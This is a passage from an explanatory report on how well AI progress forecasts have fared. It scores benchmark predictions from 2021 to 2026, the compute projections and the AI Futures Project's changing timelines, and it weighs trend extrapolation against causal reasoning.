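These records track measured quantities such as cost, speed and size, so they are relevant to training compute, loss and capability indices. They help little in judging whether a particular method, such as state-space layers, will last. A series for solar panel prices continues when manufacturers change how they make the panels, just as the airspeed record continued when jets replaced propellers. The general lesson from airspeed is to ask whether a successor technology is on the way and who will pay for it. For AI, the closest parallel is spending on training.

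Base rates for jumps in other technologies transfer badly to machine learning. AI Impacts included two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, and found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate in either, but it had only two years of earlier results for image recognition. A ten-year jump is also much larger in a fast-moving field. METR's time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, so a ten-year jump would multiply them by ten billion. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell as much between February and November 2026 as it would have in about five years at the earlier rate. That is a striking break in the trend, but it is too small to count as even a moderate jump in AI Impacts' study.

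Farmer and Lafond's error formula is the most useful of these tools if the volatility is estimated from the AI series itself. Among the technologies they studied, those that improved faster also had larger shocks, with volatility of about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. The fastest, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3-fold a year, while training compute has grown 5-fold a year. Extrapolated to tenfold yearly growth, the relation would imply typical yearly shocks of about sixfold, but METR's horizons have been steadier than that. However, METR's record covers only about seven years, so a five-year forecast from it would have nearly twice the expected squared error of one based on twenty years of equally volatile data.

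## How forecasts built on machine learning trends have fared

Since 2021, forecasters have published many numerical predictions about AI for specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to begin scoring the predictions. Most of them underestimated progress, although the forecasters who expected the fastest progress sometimes overestimated it.

### Forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%.

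Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, scored the first year's forecasts. Forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but models scored 50.3% and 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Measured in log odds, MATH scores improved almost four times as much as predicted. Models also improved somewhat faster than predicted at classifying videos. They fell short of predictions only on a robustness test, which uses images altered to fool models.

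The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of timing. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have been too high. But a longer-range forecast, which depends less on a single day, was also low. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict MATH scores in 2026, and 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

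Forecasters couldn't have extended a trend on MATH, because hardly any models had been tested on it. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested instead using the base rate of how much scores usually rise after a benchmark first appears. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. This example shows that such a leap had a precedent, but a single case can't establish a base rate.

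Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, which were much more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4%, at the 66th. He had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. The crowd on Metaculus, an open forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low. Their median was 72.5%, while Steinhardt estimated that combining two published models would already have given 74.2%.

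Forecasters in a larger tournament also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for it in 2022, some of them subject experts and some superforecasters, who have proven records on general questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had put the probability of the scores that AI models reached at 21% for MATH, 25% for MMLU and 44% for QuALITY, a reading test. Superforecasters had put it at 9%, 7% and 20%.

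### Predictions from fitted formulas

Formulas are easier to test than human forecasters, because researchers can fit a formula without the latest models and then check its predictions against their results. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) ran this test on formulas that predict performance from training compute. When the fit was extended to models with ten times as much compute, the errors averaged 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so a forecaster can expect to make useful predictions that far ahead for an average score, but not for a particular skill.

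In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six formulas on 38 past models, then used one to forecast future performance. The formula converts a model's release date into a general rating, and that rating into a benchmark score. They forecast that at the start of 2026 the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. They warned that this might be too low because the formula ignored recent gains from reasoning. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%.

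### A survey of forecasts for 2025

People made almost the same mistake on SWE-bench Verified. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress over the year. Most were early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecast for the benchmark as 88%.

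They were very accurate on two other benchmarks, FrontierMath and RE-Bench (a set of machine learning research problems on which human experts score 1). The FrontierMath success was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. People who answered before the announcement predicted too little progress and those who answered afterwards predicted slightly too much, so their errors offset each other in the overall median.

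The respondents could also give intervals they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained it, so they were very well calibrated. The share was only 58% for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the median respondent underestimated by almost half. Many had extended a trend of two- to threefold yearly growth, partly from an outdated starting figure. Even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, while revenue reached $30.4 billion.

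| Forecast made | Forecasters | Quantity and date | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hypermind | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2021 | Hypermind | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| 2022 | Hypermind | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Early 2025 | AI Digest | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Early 2025 | AI Digest | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
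| Early 2025 | AI Digest | Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Early 2025 | AI Digest | OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Early 2025 | AI Digest | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Early 2025 | AI Digest | Revenue of three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some forecasts of AI's effects on society were too high and others too low. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

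Accuracy on short-range forecasts was also little guide to whose timeline was right, because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what they imply. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later.

### Extending the trend compared with judgement

Whether people would have done better by extending the trend depends on which trend they chose. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. By the end of the year, that horizon would have reached about 3.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, the long-run pace, or about 6.4 hours if it doubled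 every four months, the more recent pace.

The median expert predicted a time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5, so the panel in effect extended the older trend. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which was already within about 20 minutes of both forecasts.

The writer Benjamin Todd made a similar choice. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored his own predictions alongside other people's. He explained that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often predicted a rate halfway between the old and new ones. As a member of the institute's panel, he forecast in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most of the panel forecast a lower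 score, but AI had reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd found that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly so. What they predicted would happen in six months usually happened in 6 to 18 months. AI progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

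Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, also forecast slower progress than the new trend implied. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that by early March, her January forecast of the 50% time horizon for the end of 2026 already looked clearly too low.

Since 2024, extending the most recent trend has predicted benchmark results better than most experts have. But nearly all of this evidence comes from a single period in which progress sped up. In such a period, extending the newest trend works better than averaging it with an older one, and the ranking would reverse after a lasting slowdown. The evidence also doesn't show that extrapolation is better than judgement in general, because forecasters still had to judge where the trend line should start.

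### Compute growth to 2030

Some published timelines depend on more trends continuing than others do. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, relies mainly on compute. It examines how a quantity has grown and why, then assumes the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it can't. If training compute kept growing 4- to 5-fold a year, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025, on clusters costing around $200 billion.

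The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. A 1,000-fold increase takes 4.6 years at 4.5-fold a year, but ten years at twofold. The 4.5-fold trend also has to end eventually, because Epoch AI expected total AI chip capacity to grow only 2.3-fold a year, and the largest runs already used about 2.5% of it. If those runs stopped getting longer but their compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, one run would need all the available capacity by about 2031.

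Epoch AI predicted abilities by extending trends on benchmarks where models were already improving. It expected, for instance, that by 2030 AI would write complex scientific software from plain-language descriptions and help mathematicians formalise proof sketches. It did not predict when AI would match skilled people at every cognitive task, because no benchmark covers all such tasks and AI had made no progress on some of them.

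A year later, predicting abilities from training compute looks less reliable, because most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That doesn't necessarily mean the forecast of abilities was too high.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, described in *AI 2027* how AI might automate AI research during 2027 and quickly become far more capable than people. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

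Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, though, slightly exceeded the prediction. With more data, the group raised its estimate of the pace to 75% in July and to 70–90% in August. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated progress, while most panels underestimated it.

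The group's current forecasts use a model of how AI speeds up AI research. One milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
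|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: 2029; Lifland: early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All: probably during 2027 |

The first three rows give median dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date in April partly because it assumed a shorter doubling time for METR's horizons. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that relying on horizons had serious weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The August update added two other methods, based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

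The simplest version of the uplift method has three inputs, for which these are Kokotajlo's estimates:

1. Present uplift is 2×, so uplift minus one is 1.
2. An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20×, so uplift minus one has to reach 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings.
3. Each doubling takes 5 months, so the milestone is 21 months away, in May 2028.

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date would be November 2027. If present uplift were only 1.04×, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, it would be spring 2030. The group's three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But horizons, uplift and revenue have all grown at the same few companies over the same few years, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent.

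### The revision of November 2026

The November revision followed METR's finding that benchmark progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025. The company's index had been rising by about 15 points a year and then rose by about 29, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, which implies that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

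In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an effect that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, therefore set several simple extrapolations beside it:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
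| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

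Most of these dates are right only if a speed-up that was about 13 months old lasts for roughly another year. By Lindy's law, the speed-up would have an even chance of lasting until December 2027. The February date is the least secure, because it also depends on the full model being right about how automation compounds, and the unfiltered version of that model had just made predictions that were far off. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a smaller effect in May 2026, the date moved later.

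### Why the expert panel gives later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to reach a comparable level decades later. It defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier.

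These dates apply only if the milestone arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The AI Futures Project gives a similar or higher chance of a more demanding level of ability before 2028, so different definitions don't explain the gap.

The panel's median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, that implies a doubling time of 18 to 23 months, depending on when in 2030 it happens. Even at the older trend's doubling time of seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. Superforecasters expected it by 2028, which implies a doubling time of 8 to 13 months. The medians for two questions needn't describe the same person, but together they suggest that the panel expected progress to stay on the old trend in 2026 and then slow considerably.

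The groups also differ on whether progress on checkable tasks will carry over to all other tasks. The AI Futures Project expects automated research to remove the remaining obstacles soon after it arrives. The panel's definition requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, including those with little data and no clear way to score the work, so one difficult occupation could delay the date by years.

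Some of the gap may be out of date, because the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, six months before METR's report on Anthropic and before most of the year's results in mathematics. Panellists had already become more confident that AI would be a major technology. On a ten-point scale of expected impact by 2040, superforecasters had moved up by 0.39 points since the previous summer and experts by 0.20.

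### How a possible break changes a date

Suppose a measure of ability doubles every 4 months and has to grow 64-fold to reach a milestone. That is six doublings, or 24 months. If the pace halves after a year, when three doublings remain, each of those takes 8 months and the milestone arrives after 12 + 24 = 36 months. If the pace doubles instead, each takes 2 months and the milestone arrives after 12 + 6 = 18 months.

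Two forecasters can agree on all the past data and still give these three outcomes different probabilities:

| | Arrival | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace doubles | 18 months | 30% | 10% |
| Pace stays the same | 24 months | 50% | 30% |
| Pace halves | 36 months | 20% | 60% |
| Average arrival | | 24.6 months | 30.6 months |
| Median arrival | | 24 months | 36 months |

The two forecasts' medians are a year apart, and more analysis of the historical data would not settle which is right. Halving the pace of progress would add 12 months, while doubling it would remove only 6, so equal chances of each would make the average date later.

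Forecasts diverge much more for more distant milestones. If the measure had to grow 4,096-fold, or twelve doublings, the unbroken trend would take 48 months. If the pace halved after the first year, it would take 84 months, and if the pace doubled, 30. The gap between the fast and slow cases grows from 18 months to 54. If growth might also stop before the milestone is reached, the milestone has no average date, though it still has a median date as long as stopping is less likely than not. The panel's question about whether the milestone will happen therefore matters as much as its question about when.

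### Does extrapolation need an explanation?

Critics of extrapolation argue that past growth gives no reason to expect more unless its cause continues, so a trend line without a causal explanation is not evidence about the future. Their argument is strongest when two causes fit the same trend but imply different futures. For example, progress sped up at Anthropic, and if AI assistance was the cause, the speed-up could lead to further ones. If the cause was instead a temporary surge in the number of experiments, progress would slow when the company ran short of chips.

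Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks compute for experiments was about as important as AI assistance in speeding up progress. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. In one model Tadepalli cites, doubling the growth of experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Some staff reports of uplift from AI also seem too high. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI's researchers were asked how much of their team they would give up to keep the latest models, their answers implied an uplift of only about 1.3×.

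The two causes may be linked. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, so some of the effect of extra experiments would be due to AI. But extra compute still costs money, and a speed-up that depends on it is less likely to compound.

Defenders of extrapolation reply that forecasts based on causal arguments have been less accurate than those that extend the trend. The reasons people gave in the AI Digest survey support them. Many who underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of hacking, had not extended the trend but argued that companies would avoid reporting high scores. Pessimists about OSWorld argued that language models were bad at interpreting screens, but models could do many of the tasks without looking at a screen. Energy analysts had made a similar mistake about solar power.

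Forecasts of fast progress based on causal arguments were also wrong. Epoch AI's analyst had thought 75% a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath, because models seemed likely to master its graduate-level problems. The actual score was 40.7%, almost exactly the median respondent's forecast.

Most of those stories were guesses about a single obstacle, which is the best answer to this record. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 also relied on causes, but he estimated the size of each, added them up and allowed for error, and he did well. People who extrapolate trends also use causal judgement when they decide whether a trend began in 2019 or 2024. An unexplained trend is still some evidence about the next year, because the causes of progress usually don't all change that quickly, so critics go too far when they say it is no evidence. Over five or ten years the causes often do all change, so for forecasts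 that long, explaining the trend matters more than how well a line fits the past data.

Causal reasoning may be the only way to forecast progress on tasks that AI can't yet do. In Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation works well for tasks on which AI has some minimal competence. But a task with scores near zero has no trend to extrapolate. A 2016 list of what AI could do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, all of which seemed central nine years later. Erdil likewise criticizes economists who estimate AI's effect on output from the tasks that current models can help with, because new abilities would add to those tasks.

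*AI in 2030* named proving a substantial new theorem without human help as a task on which scaling had not yet brought much improvement. Todd reports that about a year later, by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

Erdil instead asks how hard a task is in principle, using the brain as proof that a solution exists. In one calculation, he assumes that discovering algorithms as good as the brain's takes more compute than researchers have used so far (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP) but no more than the 10⁴⁵ FLOP that physics would have allowed evolution. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, a 1,000-fold increase in compute by 2030 gives about a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher.

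That number depends heavily on the upper limit. If the limit were 10³⁶ instead of 10⁴⁵, the same reasoning would give 30–50% before any discount. Reasoning from first principles can show that a sudden new ability is possible, but it predicts when much less precisely than a trend predicts when the next point on a benchmark will be reached. Forecasters who extrapolate trends can also choose measures that include tasks current models can't do. METR's longest tasks were far beyond the models of 2019, yet progress on short tasks predicted fairly well when later models would complete them. This helps only when the new tasks resemble the old ones, so success on software tasks would not have shown when AI could repair a car.
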